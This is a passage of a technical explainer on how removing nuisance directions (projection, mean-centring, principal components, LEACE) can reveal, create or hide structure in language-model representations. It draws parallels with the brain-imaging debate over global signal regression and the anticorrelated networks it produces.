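# When removing nuisance directions reveals, creates or hides structure in model representations

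## What is a nuisance direction, and how is it removed?

A nuisance direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that researchers think carries variation irrelevant to their question. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers that reflect many things together, including topic, language, tone, length, and usually a large component that nearly all texts share. Researchers who want to study one of these often subtract some of the others first. This takes a line or two of code and often helps, but it also changes the geometry of what remains, so a pattern found afterwards may come from the model or from the subtraction. Neuroscientists had the same problem and argued for more than a decade about whether to remove the brain-wide average signal from their scans.

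### Activations, probes and steering vectors

An activation h is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the activation at the last token (a word or part of a word) of a text. This vector has several thousand entries. A direction is a unit vector u in the same space, and the dot product u·h gives the component of h along u.

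Much work on language models assumes that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction. Sentiment is a well-studied case. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several fitting methods produced nearly the same direction when run on the same toy movie reviews. The paper compares directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and -1 for opposite ones.

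Suppose a researcher wants to detect positive sentiment in reviews. They can average the activations of the positive reviews and subtract the average for the negative reviews. The result, v, is called the difference of means. The researcher can use v as a probe by giving each new review the score v·h, where h is the review's activation. Positive reviews should score higher. They can also use v as a steering vector by replacing h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength, which should make the output more positive. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference of means as a widely used estimator of steering directions, and lists adding a vector in this way as one of several steering methods. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for sentiment and truthfulness in three models, and in every case the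 direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered best. So a correction that improves a probe may not improve steering, and may even harm it.

Suppose the positive reviews in the collection are also longer. The difference of means will then point partly towards length, and the "sentiment" score will rise when a reviewer merely adds words. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) defines a nuisance as an attribute distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it, and gives a toy case that fits this example. Let T be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let N be 1 for a long review and 0 for a short one. Under the score T + 0.5N, positive reviews score 1 or 1.5 and negative reviews score 0 or 0.5. This score ranks every positive review above every negative one, just as T alone does, so accuracy doesn't reveal that it also changes with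 length when sentiment stays the same.

What counts as a nuisance depends on the question. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats sentiment itself as the nuisance. It finds a sentiment direction that different tones and audiences share, removes it, and checks whether the remainder still varies with tone and audience.

### Projecting out

The most common removal is to subtract from each activation its component along the nuisance direction u:

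h' = h - (u·h)u

Projecting out a nuisance direction u leaves a vector perpendicular to u. Take two texts with activations (5,1,0) and (5,0,1), and suppose the first coordinate encodes text length and the other two encode content. The dot product of the activations is 25 and each has norm √26, so their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96. Projecting out the known nuisance direction (1,0,0) leaves (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), whose cosine is 0, so nearly all the apparent similarity came from text length.

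To remove several nuisance directions at once, the researcher makes them the columns of a matrix U and computes h' = h - UUᵀh, which removes the whole subspace they span. This formula requires the columns to be perpendicular unit vectors. Subtracting directions one after another when they are not perpendicular usually leaves a component along the earlier ones.

It makes no difference to a finished linear probe whether one cleans the activations or the probe. Write P for the operation of projecting out u, that is, P = I - uuᵀ. Then

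(Pv)·h = v·(Ph)

because both sides multiply out to v·h - (u·v)(u·h). *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) proves the same identity in one line for use in other proofs. A difference of means behaves just as simply: computing it on cleaned activations gives Pv, the cleaned version of the original. A probe that someone retrains on cleaned activations by another method, such as logistic regression, can settle on different weights, and then the equality no longer covers it.

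Text length can be a nuisance. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, built a difference-of-means probe to tell sound descriptions of a statistical method from specious ones, which were consistently shorter. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Length alone reached 0.81 overall, though it was at chance in one of their three subject areas and reached 0.94 in another. When they projected out a length direction, the probe's average AUC on subject areas it had not seen in training fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The probe was therefore detecting more than length. The drop is harder to interpret, because the probe could have lost a length cue that it shouldn't use or part of the method signal that lay along the same direction.

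The obvious estimate of u is the average long review minus the average short one, but if long reviews are mostly positive, that difference also contains sentiment. To address this, Klein takes the long-minus-short difference separately within each target class, here positive and negative reviews, and projects out both differences.

### Averages, principal components and measured confounds

Mean-centring subtracts the average activation m of a set from each member: h' = h - m. Every activation moves by the same vector, so the distances between texts, the difference of means and the ranking from a linear probe don't change. Cosines do change, sometimes greatly, because they depend on where the origin is. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring reduced the average cosine between pairs of cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Projecting out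 the direction of m removes more than subtracting m does, because it also deletes any differences between texts along that direction.

Dropping top principal components requires no labels at all. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. With the top r of them as the columns of B, the formula is

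h' = m + (I - BBᵀ)(h - m)

Dropping the first principal component assumes that the largest variation is nuisance. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where this holds: among German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, the first component separates the two languages almost exactly. The vectors are document embeddings, which come from models built for comparing texts, but the algebra is the same. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) found that when Italian summaries were added, a linear classifier could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.906 after one component was dropped and 0.634 after two. How much of the nuisance the first component captures also depends on the embedding model. For US Supreme Court summaries from two sources, it captured 98% of the linear source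 signal in one model and 5% in another.

Confound regression uses a measured value of the nuisance, z, for each item. The researcher predicts each coordinate of h from z by ordinary linear regression and keeps the residual. With b for the vector of fitted slopes and z̄ for the average of z,

h' = h - b(z - z̄)

This version doesn't change the overall average of the activations. If z only distinguishes long from short, the formula shifts the two groups so that their averages match. Global signal regression in brain imaging is a confound regression in which z is the brain-wide average. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out a practical drawback, which is that the method needs the nuisance value for every item one wants to clean, including new ones.

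### LEACE and linear guardedness

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids that requirement. The researcher fits it once on labelled data and can then apply it to unlabelled activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues designed it to guarantee linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the nuisance can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss. They proved that this is equivalent to every nuisance group having the same average activation, which is much easier to check. For labels such as long and short, it is also equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate of the activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation, and replacing every prediction in a group with the group's average prediction never increases a convex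 loss. If all the groups share one average, a constant guess therefore does as well as any linear predictor.

The theorem also shows that the direction to remove is c, the covariance between the activation and the nuisance. For long and short reviews, c is parallel to the difference between the two group averages. A linear edit achieves guardedness exactly when it maps c to zero. Projecting out c does this, but usually changes the activations more than necessary.

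A four-point example from Belrose and colleagues makes the waste visible. In terms of the running example, let the first coordinate be sentiment and the second be sentiment plus length:

| Review | Original | c projected out | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Positive, short | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Negative, long | (-1, 0) | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) |
| Negative, short | (-1, -2) | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) |

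Here c is (0,1). Both edits make length linearly undetectable. The orthogonal projection removes the second coordinate, including its sentiment content, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE rebuilds that content from the first coordinate, with a mean squared change of 1.

Whitening is the step that makes this possible. LEACE first subtracts the mean μ, then multiplies by W, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. The whitened activations have equal variance in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated. In that space it finds the part that correlates with the nuisance, undoes the whitening on that part, and subtracts the result from the original activation:

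h' = h - W⁺QW(h - μ)

Q is the orthogonal projection onto the nuisance-correlated directions in whitened space, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With a single nuisance variable and an invertible Σ, this reduces to

h' = h - c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h - μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The subtraction runs along c, but its size depends on Σ⁻¹c, the weight vector of the best linear predictor of the nuisance. These two vectors are easy to confuse. In the four-review example, the weight vector is (-1, 1). Projecting it out instead of c leaves long reviews averaging (0.5, 0.5) and short ones (-0.5, -0.5), so a linear probe can still detect length. Pradhan and Goley found their length direction by regressing length on the activations, which gives a weight vector of this kind, so the activations behind their figure of 0.79 may still contain some length information.

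LEACE is in general an oblique projection, so what it subtracts is not at right angles to the space it keeps. The probe identity then becomes v·(Ph) = (Pᵀv)·h, with a transpose on P. An oblique projection can also lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of language models, activations at certain layers of some models grew without bound, and they had to blend in an orthogonal projection to stop the growth.

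The guarantee holds only for the data used in fitting, since new data will have slightly different averages, and it does not cover nonlinear classifiers. When Kiepura and colleagues fitted LEACE to remove language from representations of the three-language Swiss summaries, a linear classifier's AUC on held-out documents fell to 0.577, but a small neural network still reached 0.923. Length can also be guarded over the whole dataset and still be readable among reviews that share a sentiment label, which He and colleagues call conditional leakage.

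### Structure revealed, created and hidden

Removing a nuisance direction reveals structure when the structure was already in the data and the nuisance obscured it. Fan and colleagues could check this in a multilingual search task because they knew which documents were counterparts in different languages. After they used LEACE to remove language information, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the right counterpart rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

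Removal creates structure when the same processing would produce that structure in data that lack it. Such structure is an artefact, and the natural check is to run the procedure on null data, which are built without the structure of interest. For example, mean-centring turns any two distinct vectors into exact opposites. Subtracting the average of (5,1,0) and (5,0,1) from each gives (0, 0.5, -0.5) and (0, -0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of -1, so their opposition carries no information about the texts. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly -1/(K-1), whatever the data.

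Removing a nuisance direction hides structure when it also removes some or all of the feature under study. If the sentiment and length directions have cosine ρ, projecting out length leaves a fraction 1 - ρ² of the sentiment direction's squared norm, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes for any two overlapping features. At ρ = 0.9, that is 19%. A faint sentiment signal after the projection is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the model originally represented sentiment.

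We cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which of these has happened. In the first worked case, the cosine fell from 0.96 to 0, which revealed a difference only because we stipulated that the first coordinate represented length. If it had represented a topic that the two texts shared, the same subtraction would have hidden their similarity.

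## What did brain imaging learn from removing the global signal?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen over time, an indirect measure of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The readings also change when a volunteer breathes more deeply or moves their head. These changes often occur across the whole brain at once, which makes unrelated regions look connected. The global signal is the average over all voxels at each moment. Global signal regression (GSR) uses linear regression to remove this signal from every voxel's time series, in the hope of also removing the effects of breathing and movement.

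Researchers developed GSR for experiments with tasks, but the controversy came from resting-state scans, in which volunteers lie still. In a typical analysis, researchers pick a small region, the seed, and correlate its time series with that of every other voxel. Without correction, most of these correlations are positive.

Fox, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks*, reported that two widespread networks in the resting brain fluctuate in opposition. During tasks that demand attention, the default mode network becomes less active and the task-positive network becomes more active. The finding was appealing because it suggested that the brain keeps up this division even when it has no task. But the team had applied GSR before computing the correlations and did not examine what GSR had contributed to the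 result.

### Why negative values must appear

In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, proved that GSR creates negative values whatever the data. Let S_i be the time series of voxel i, with its own average over time already subtracted, and let N be the number of voxels. The global signal is

g = (1/N) Σ S_i

For each voxel, GSR fits a coefficient β_i = (g·S_i)/(g·g) and keeps the residual x_i = S_i - β_i g. This is the same operation as projecting a nuisance direction out of activations. Each voxel's time series S_i is a vector, and GSR removes its component along the average of these vectors, g.

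The β_i average (g·g)/(g·g), which is 1. Adding up the residuals over all voxels therefore gives

Σ x_i = Ng - Ng = 0

at every time point. Now take any voxel s as the seed. The regression coefficient of voxel i on the seed is (x_s·x_i)/(x_s·x_s), and because the residuals sum to zero, these coefficients do too. The seed's coefficient on itself is 1. The others must then sum to -1, so at least one of them is negative. Nothing here is specific to brains, and the same constraint applies to a set of concept vectors after someone removes their average.

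Murphy and colleagues stated that correlations after GSR must sum to zero or less, but this requires the voxels' residuals to have equal variance. Suppose four voxels have residuals equal to 1, -2, 0.5 and 0.5 times the same fluctuation. The residuals sum to zero, as GSR requires, but the first voxel's correlations with the others are -1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1. Murphy and Fox (2017), in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity*, state accurately that the regression coefficients average exactly zero and the correlations are only approximately centred on zero.

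The fewer independent signals there are, the more negative the correlations become. If N independent signals have equal variance, every β_i is 1, so GSR is equivalent to mean-centring. Because all pairs are alike, each pair of residuals has the correlation -1/(N-1) given earlier for centred vectors of equal length. This is -1 for two signals, -0.5 for three, -0.11 for ten and about -0.00002 for 50,000. GSR would therefore do almost nothing to a brain made of 50,000 unrelated voxels. But real voxels belong to networks that fluctuate together, so there are far fewer independent signals than voxels.

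At the other extreme, suppose the brain has just two independent networks, and all the voxels within a network carry the same signal. If network A fills a fraction p of the brain, the residuals satisfy

p x_A + (1 - p) x_B = 0

This makes x_B a negative multiple of x_A, so their correlation is exactly -1 for every value of p, and would be even if the two networks had started with a correlation of 0.9. When Murphy and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of noisy signals, every pair ended with a correlation of -1.

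Network size does affect how much of each signal survives. If A fills 90% of the brain and the two signals have equal variance, A keeps about 1% of its variance and B keeps about 99%, because the global signal is nearly a copy of A. This is a practical concern because, as Murphy and Fox note, the global signal resembles the time course of the default mode network in scans with little noise.

The general formula for two voxels is

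cov(x_i, x_j) = cov(S_i, S_j) - cov(S_i, g) cov(S_j, g) / var(g)

A negative correlation after GSR therefore means that two voxels vary together less than their correlations with the global signal would predict. They may still have risen and fallen together in the original recording. In the resting scans of Murphy and colleagues, the default mode and task-positive networks had average correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 with the global signal. At those values, GSR makes any correlation below 0.50 between the networks negative, and a correlation of +0.2 becomes about -0.62.

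### Network size, delays and group differences

Simulations show this effect in less extreme conditions. Murphy and Fox describe 2011 work by Anderson and colleagues in which GSR introduced anticorrelations between any two simulated networks, whose strength depended linearly on the networks' size. Murphy and colleagues had found a related effect with 100 simulated voxels. They inserted a wave into some voxels and left the rest with only noise and a slow, breathing-like fluctuation. After GSR, the voxels without the wave correlated negatively with it. With a strong wave in only 10% of voxels, their average correlation was already -0.3.

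Small delays can have the same result. In another simulation, Murphy and colleagues gave 4,096 voxels the same wave, shifted by up to an eighth of a cycle, and added noise. The voxels correlated positively before GSR, but afterwards about half correlated negatively with a chosen region. For a wave that repeats every ten seconds, an eighth of a cycle is 1.25 seconds, and the timing of the blood response can differ between brain areas by about that much. Two areas whose neurons fire together could therefore appear negatively correlated after GSR merely because blood reaches one later.

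In *Trouble at Rest*, Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012) thought that the debate over negative correlations had distracted researchers from a worse problem in comparing groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers. Their simulated brain had three regions of 100 voxels each. In group A, all three regions were independent. Group B differed only in that regions 1 and 2 shared a signal. After global signal regression (GSR), the groups differed in their correlations within every region and between every pair of regions.

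The covariance formula shows how this happens. In this design each voxel is the sum of its region's signal and independent noise of equal variance, which gives the following expected correlations between voxels:

| Voxels compared | Group A, before GSR | Group B, before GSR | Group A, after GSR | Group B, after GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in region 1, or both in region 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
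| Both in region 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Region 1 with region 2 | 0 | 0.50 | -0.20 | 0.16 |
| Region 1 or 2 with region 3 | 0 | 0 | -0.20 | -0.28 |

Region 3 is identical in the two groups and unrelated to the other regions in both. But the shared signal in group B dominates that group's global signal, so GSR subtracts more from regions 1 and 2 and less from region 3. A researcher who saw only the last two columns might report two false findings: that patients have weaker connections within region 1, and that they have stronger opposition between regions 1 and 3.

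Saad and colleagues also tested whether GSR removes false differences between groups that differ only in their nuisance signals. Doubling a background fluctuation that all regions shared equally made the groups appear to differ, and GSR correctly removed the difference. Doubling the random noise in individual voxels also created a false difference, but GSR left it in place. They considered the first situation unlikely in practice because breathing and heart rate affect some regions more than others, and concluded that researchers should stop using GSR in connectivity studies.

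The demonstration deliberately used no real scans, because nobody knows the true correlations in a real brain. This makes the distortion clear but leaves open how large it is in practice. Murphy and Fox raise the same doubt about models with only a few regions, and the formula -1/(N-1) partly supports it. The more independent signals the brain has, the less GSR pushes the correlation between any particular pair toward negative values.

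### Two papers, opposite advice

In one experiment from 2009, Murphy and colleagues scanned eight volunteers who held their breath, which produces a large change across the whole brain, and watched a flashing checkerboard, which activates the visual cortex. The researchers controlled both events, so they knew roughly what a successful correction should leave. If GSR had removed only the effect of breath-holding, the map of correlations with the visual cortex would have matched the map from a session without breath-holding. The maps differed, and the regions of negative correlation moved when the researchers changed the timing of one task relative to the other. When the two responses overlapped, GSR also removed much of the visual response.

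Murphy and colleagues then scanned twelve volunteers at rest and measured correlations with a seed in a hub of the default mode network. Before GSR, negative correlations passed the threshold in at most 0.59% of any volunteer's brain. After GSR, they did so in about 5% of the brain on average. The voxels that became most negative had correlated least with the seed beforehand, as expected if GSR mainly shifts the whole distribution downwards. A separate correction for changes in breathing depth left the correlations almost unchanged. They concluded that GSR was the most likely cause of the anticorrelated networks.

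This shows convincingly that GSR produced the negative correlations, but it is weaker evidence that the opposition between the networks is spurious. Even if two networks really did oppose each other, a strong fluctuation common to both could make their raw correlation positive. Breathing depth is only one possible source of such a fluctuation.

Fox, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *The Global Signal and Observed Anticorrelated Resting State Brain Networks*, accepted the mathematics but recommended the opposite. According to Murphy and Fox's later summary, the 2009 paper argued that several features of the anticorrelated networks could not come from GSR, that GSR made correlations within known brain systems easier to detect, and that it brought the correlation maps closer to known anatomy.

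Part of the defence is that the constraint requires some negative values but doesn't determine where they fall. It also doesn't require them to fall in the same places in different people or to be statistically significant across a group, and some datasets show no significant anticorrelations after GSR. So a consistent map of two opposed networks needs a further explanation.

A consistent map of negative correlations after GSR needn't reflect neural opposition, however. By the covariance formula, the correlations before GSR determine where the negative values appear, so a consistent map shows that the original data had consistent structure. That structure could simply be that some regions correlate with the seed less strongly than others do. Murphy and colleagues suggested breathing as the source. It affects the default mode network especially strongly, so in most people, regions outside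 that network would correlate less with a seed inside it.

### Anticorrelations without GSR

A more direct test is to look for the anticorrelations after a correction that does not impose the zero-sum constraint. Chai, Nieto Castañón and colleagues (2012), in *Anticorrelations in resting state networks without global signal regression*, applied CompCor to resting scans of fifteen people. This method takes the top principal components of the signal in white matter and in the fluid around the brain, where neural activity should contribute little, and regresses them out of every voxel. The researchers first trimmed the edges of these areas to keep the signal of interest, from grey matter at the boundary, out of the regressors.

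With neither correction, the seed in the default mode network had no negative correlations. When Chai and colleagues removed three or more components from each tissue, the seed correlated negatively with all six task-positive regions they tested, though less strongly than after GSR. They had chosen the six regions partly from these same maps, which favours a positive result, but the whole-brain maps showed the same pattern.

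As a control, Chai and colleagues also tested two regions in the visual cortex that they expected to be unrelated to the seed. The seed had a significant negative correlation with them after GSR, but no significant correlation after CompCor with three or more components. This seems to me the most informative result in the dispute, because it shows that in the same scans GSR strengthened a negative correlation that CompCor also found and produced another that CompCor did not.

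Nalci, Rao and Liu (2017), in *Global signal regression acts as a temporal downweighting process in resting-state fMRI*, defended the anticorrelations in another way. They found that GSR mostly shrinks the data at moments when the global signal is far from zero and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. They then discarded those moments instead of applying the regression, and computed correlations from the remaining data. The maps resembled those from GSR, including the anticorrelation between the two networks. Since they had not altered the remaining data, they inferred that the anticorrelations were already in the recording.

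Choosing moments when the average is near zero can itself create negative correlations, which weakens the inference. If two signals average exactly zero at some moment, one must be the negative of the other. If two independent random signals are normally distributed with equal variance, their correlation is about -0.75 in the half of the time points where their average is closest to zero, even though no values have been changed. Nalci and colleagues compared their maps with maps from randomly chosen moments, which shows that the choice of moments matters. Ruling out this artefact would require a comparison with simulated networks known to be independent.

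Murphy and Fox review other evidence that avoids some of these problems. In awake rats, one study found an anticorrelation between part of the frontal cortex and the amygdala both with and without GSR. The anticorrelation was absent in anaesthetised rats even after GSR, so GSR alone cannot account for it. Murphy and Fox also cite recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain. These supported both positive and negative fMRI correlations, but GSR produced some negative correlations that the electrodes did not show. When researchers included the soft tissue of the head in the global signal, GSR produced a clear artefact, making the eye sockets anticorrelate with brain regions.

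Magnetoencephalography provides separate evidence because it detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and so doesn't depend on blood flow. *Fast transient networks in spontaneous human brain activity* (2014) used it to identify brain states that last 100 to 200 milliseconds. It found an anticorrelation between the default mode network and parietal parts of an attention network, consistent with the brain being unable to pass directly between two of these states. Overall, the evidence favours some real opposition between the networks, but probably a weaker one than the maps after GSR suggest.

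### What the global signal contains

The case for GSR depends partly on the global signal being mostly nuisance, and much of it is. Murphy and Fox list head movement, heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and carbon dioxide in the blood among the sources that affect the whole brain, and measurements of several of these share variance with the global signal.

But the global signal also reflects neural activity. In monkeys, electrical activity at a single site in the cortex correlated positively with fMRI signals across nearly the whole cortex. In humans, the global signal fluctuates more in people whose brain waves indicate lower alertness, and caffeine reduces the fluctuations while raising alertness. Murphy and Fox conclude that the neural share probably varies between brain regions and datasets, and that it is hard to separate from the rest using fMRI data alone.

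The global signal also differs between people. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* (2019) examined how strongly it appears in different parts of the brain. The differences between individuals followed the layout of well-known brain networks, and one pattern correlated with a broad measure of life outcomes and psychological function. This correlation doesn't show that the relevant part of the signal is neural, but it does mean that GSR may remove information about the traits that a study of individual differences tries to explain.

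### The 2017 consensus

Kevin Murphy and Michael Fox, who were first authors on the opposing 2009 papers, wrote their 2017 paper together. They agreed that GSR forces some values to be negative and can create anticorrelations in simulated data that had none. Anticorrelations in human scans, they agreed, could be artefacts of the same kind, but researchers cannot easily tell which ones are because they have no independent measure of the true correlations. They recommended particular care when groups differ in their noise or in the structure of their networks, as in the simulations by Saad and colleagues.

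Their main conclusion was that no single way of processing the data reveals the brain's true nature, and that the right choice depends on the question. They compared the problem to ripples on a pond on a windy day. The ripples that cover the whole pond show the wind's direction, but someone trying to find where a pebble fell may have to remove them first. GSR seems useful for predicting which regions become relatively more or less active during a task, while the uncorrected data may be better for predicting how recordings from electrodes in two regions will correlate as a person's alertness changes.

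The analogy works well for choosing a method, but it doesn't show whether two networks oppose each other. Global signal regression (GSR) poses little problem for a claim about relative activity, since subtracting an average is a natural way to define "relative". The 2005 claim was stronger and needs evidence that doesn't depend on GSR.

The practical benefits of GSR were mixed too. Murphy and Fox cite studies in which GSR improved the match with anatomical connections, made positive correlations more specific, and reduced the effects of breathing and movement. But another study found that GSR could make correlations more sensitive to movement. Its effect on agreement between repeated scans varied with the measure and the volunteers' age. In some studies it strengthened the relation between connectivity and cognitive ability or symptoms, but in a study of autism it made relations with behaviour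 harder to find.

By then, journal reviewers often asked researchers to run an analysis both with and without GSR. Murphy and Fox supported this but warned that a result that disappears without GSR might be an artefact, or might only be visible after some correction for global fluctuations. They observed that other corrections usually give results similar to GSR, while using no correction can give quite different ones. Agreement among corrections is somewhat reassuring, but less so if they all remove nearly the same signal.

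### Alternatives and current use

The most direct alternative is to record the nuisance separately. Researchers can measure breathing with a chest belt and pulse with a finger sensor, then regress the effects of both out of the scan. Because these regressors don't come from the voxels under study, the residuals need not sum to zero. The regression can still remove neural activity that varies with breathing or heart rate, and regressing out a measured confound can cause problems when researchers later train a decoder. Many existing datasets also lack these recordings.

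Component methods, such as CompCor, estimate noise from the scan itself. CompCor's weakness, as Saad and colleagues point out, is that the average signal from untrimmed white matter correlates mainly with grey matter and with the global signal, so regressing it out can amount to GSR. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits a scan into components that researchers can classify as signal or noise. Temporal ICA looks for components with independent time courses, so it can separate several global fluctuations and remove only those that look like noise. The result depends on that classification. DiCER (diffuse cluster estimation and regression) finds large clusters of voxels that fluctuate together and regresses out a representative signal for each. It can capture widespread fluctuations that a single average misses, but it also derives its regressors from the data under study.

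*Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression* (2016) still regresses out the global signal, but first shifts it in time for each voxel to account for the delays that caused trouble in the 2009 simulations. The aim is to reduce false correlations, both positive and negative. Murphy and Fox caution that every such method changes the correlations in some way, and that interpreting them remains a problem even without the zero-sum constraint.

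GSR is still used. In *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model predicts emergence and structure*, Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues (2026) simulated the mouse cortex as 34 regions with realistic connections. They fitted the simulation to fMRI data without GSR, then applied GSR to both the simulation and the real scans. The correlations between pairs of regions in the simulation matched those in the scans moderately well, with a correlation of 0.57, and both showed opposition between parts of the default mode network and a sensory region.

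The simulated cortex has no breathing or head motion, so its global signal comes from the simulated neural activity and its random inputs. This supports the idea that brain networks can generate global fluctuations themselves. Fasoli and colleagues argue that the match after GSR is not a trivial consequence of the fit, because they never fitted the model to data after GSR. But if the global signal is the average of the same regions, the covariances before GSR completely determine those after it, and the model already matched the correlations before GSR at 0.55. GSR had to produce negative values in both the model and the data. The similar locations of these values support the model, but this evidence is not independent of the earlier match.

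## How can removing a shared component create opposites that were not there?

Global signal regression forces some values to be negative because the residuals add up to zero. Subtracting the average from any set of vectors has the same effect, even if the vectors are random.

### The centring identity

Take any K vectors and subtract their average from each. Call the results w_1 to w_K. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero, and multiplying it out gives

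Σ |w_k|² + Σ w_j·w_k = 0

where the second sum runs over all K(K-1) ordered pairs of different vectors. If every w_k has the same length r, the first sum is Kr², and each term in the second is r² times the cosine between two centred vectors. The cosines therefore add up to -K, and their average is

-K / (K(K-1)) = -1/(K-1)

The original vectors could have pointed anywhere. The average is -1 for two vectors, -0.25 for five and -0.006 for 171.

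If the lengths differ, the identity fixes the average dot product but not the average cosine. Suppose four of five centred vectors are identical and the fifth points the other way and is four times as long. Four of the ten pairs have a cosine of -1 and six have a cosine of 1, so the average cosine is 0.2 instead of -0.25. With roughly equal lengths, the average is close to -1/(K-1).

In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Bruno Abrahao used the identity to withdraw a claim of his own. Late in the training of an image classifier, the average activations of the K classes tend to form a regular simplex, a shape in which every pair of centred averages has a cosine of -1/(K-1). In an earlier version of the work, Abrahao had grouped a language model's tokens into ten categories and found an average cosine of about -0.10. He took its closeness to the ideal of -0.111 as a sign that language models form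 the same shape. But random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better, as the identity implies they should. He withdrew the earlier version before review, and suspects that similar claims by other researchers fail for the same reason.

The average cosine is uninformative, but the spread of the cosines can still be evidence of a regular simplex, in which all the cosines are equal. Centring forces equal cosines for three vectors of equal length, but not for ten vectors. Abrahao also looked for a subtler pattern, in which pairs of frequent categories point in more nearly opposite directions than pairs of rare ones, and found it in all 14 models he tested. But the pattern was just as strong when he shuffled the category labels among tokens of similar frequency, so he dropped that claim too.

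### Two clusters become exact opposites

An average of -0.006 looks harmless, so a researcher with 171 concept vectors might think that centring can do little damage. But an average near zero can conceal very strong negative values. Suppose a fraction p of the vectors belong to cluster A, whose mean is a, and the rest to cluster B, whose mean is b. The grand mean is pa + (1-p)b, and subtracting it from the two cluster means gives

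a - m = (1-p)(a-b)

b - m = -p(a-b)

These are multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, so their cosine is exactly -1, as it was for the two simulated brain networks. This holds for any number of vectors and any original angle between the clusters, provided that a and b differ. If 170 vectors form two tight clusters of 85, their cosines after centring will be near 1 within each cluster and near -1 between them, while the overall average is still -0.006.

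Looser clusters show a weaker version of the effect. Suppose each vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one that all the vectors share, with squared length 20; one that only its own cluster shares, with squared length 2; and one that is unique to it, with squared length 1. The two clusters are different but not opposed, since their cluster-specific parts are perpendicular. The cosines between individual vectors are as follows when the clusters are large and equal in size:

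| Vectors compared | Original | Only the shared part removed | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Different clusters | 0.87 | 0 | -0.50 |

The clusters are real, and centring makes them easier to see, but it also adds the negative sign between them. The grand mean contains half of what is specific to A and half of what is specific to B, so subtracting it leaves every A vector with a negative amount of B.

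Whether two groups look like opposites also depends on what else is in the collection. Suppose the representations of texts about cats average (4, 1) and those of texts about dogs average (4, -1), so their cosine is 0.88. If the collection holds only these two groups in equal numbers, centring moves the averages to (0, 1) and (0, -1), which are exact opposites. If it also holds an equally large group of texts about aeroplanes, which average (-2, 0), the grand mean is (2, 0). Centring then moves cats and dogs to (2, 1) and (2, -1), and their cosine is 0.6, even though the model's original representations of them are the same in both cases.

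### Estimating the nuisance from the data under study

For the two texts in the first section, (5,1,0) and (5,0,1), projecting out the known nuisance direction, (1,0,0), left a cosine of 0, while mean-centring left exact opposites. A researcher who does not know the nuisance direction might instead project out the direction of the texts' average, (5, 0.5, 0.5). This gives a cosine of -1, as mean-centring did.

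The two nuisance directions are only about 8 degrees apart, but removing one makes the texts look unrelated and removing the other makes them look opposite. The small error matters because the average is tilted towards the content of both texts, and this content is all that remains once the large shared component is removed. As in GSR, projecting out the direction of a set's own average always leaves vectors that sum to zero, so the centring identity applies here too.

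A larger set reduces the error if its texts have unrelated content. If K texts have the form (5, content) and their contents are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, every pair has a cosine of -1/(K-1) after centring. For 100 texts, this is about -0.01.

The researcher could also estimate the nuisance from outside texts. Subtracting the average of n outside texts of the same form from each of the original two leaves a cosine of 1/(n+1), which is 0.33 for two outside texts and 0.01 for 100. The error is now positive because the same unwanted content from the outside texts has entered both vectors. The estimate can therefore be noisy, but in this case the noise does not make the vectors look opposed.

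Computing the average from separate data does not prevent false opposites if those data have the same structure. In the example of the looser clusters, the average of a fresh sample from A and B would again contain half of each cluster's specific part, and subtracting it would again give -0.50. The sample has to lack the contrast under study. For example, a researcher testing whether representations of two topics oppose each other could compute the average from texts about neither topic.

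### Mean patterns in brain imaging

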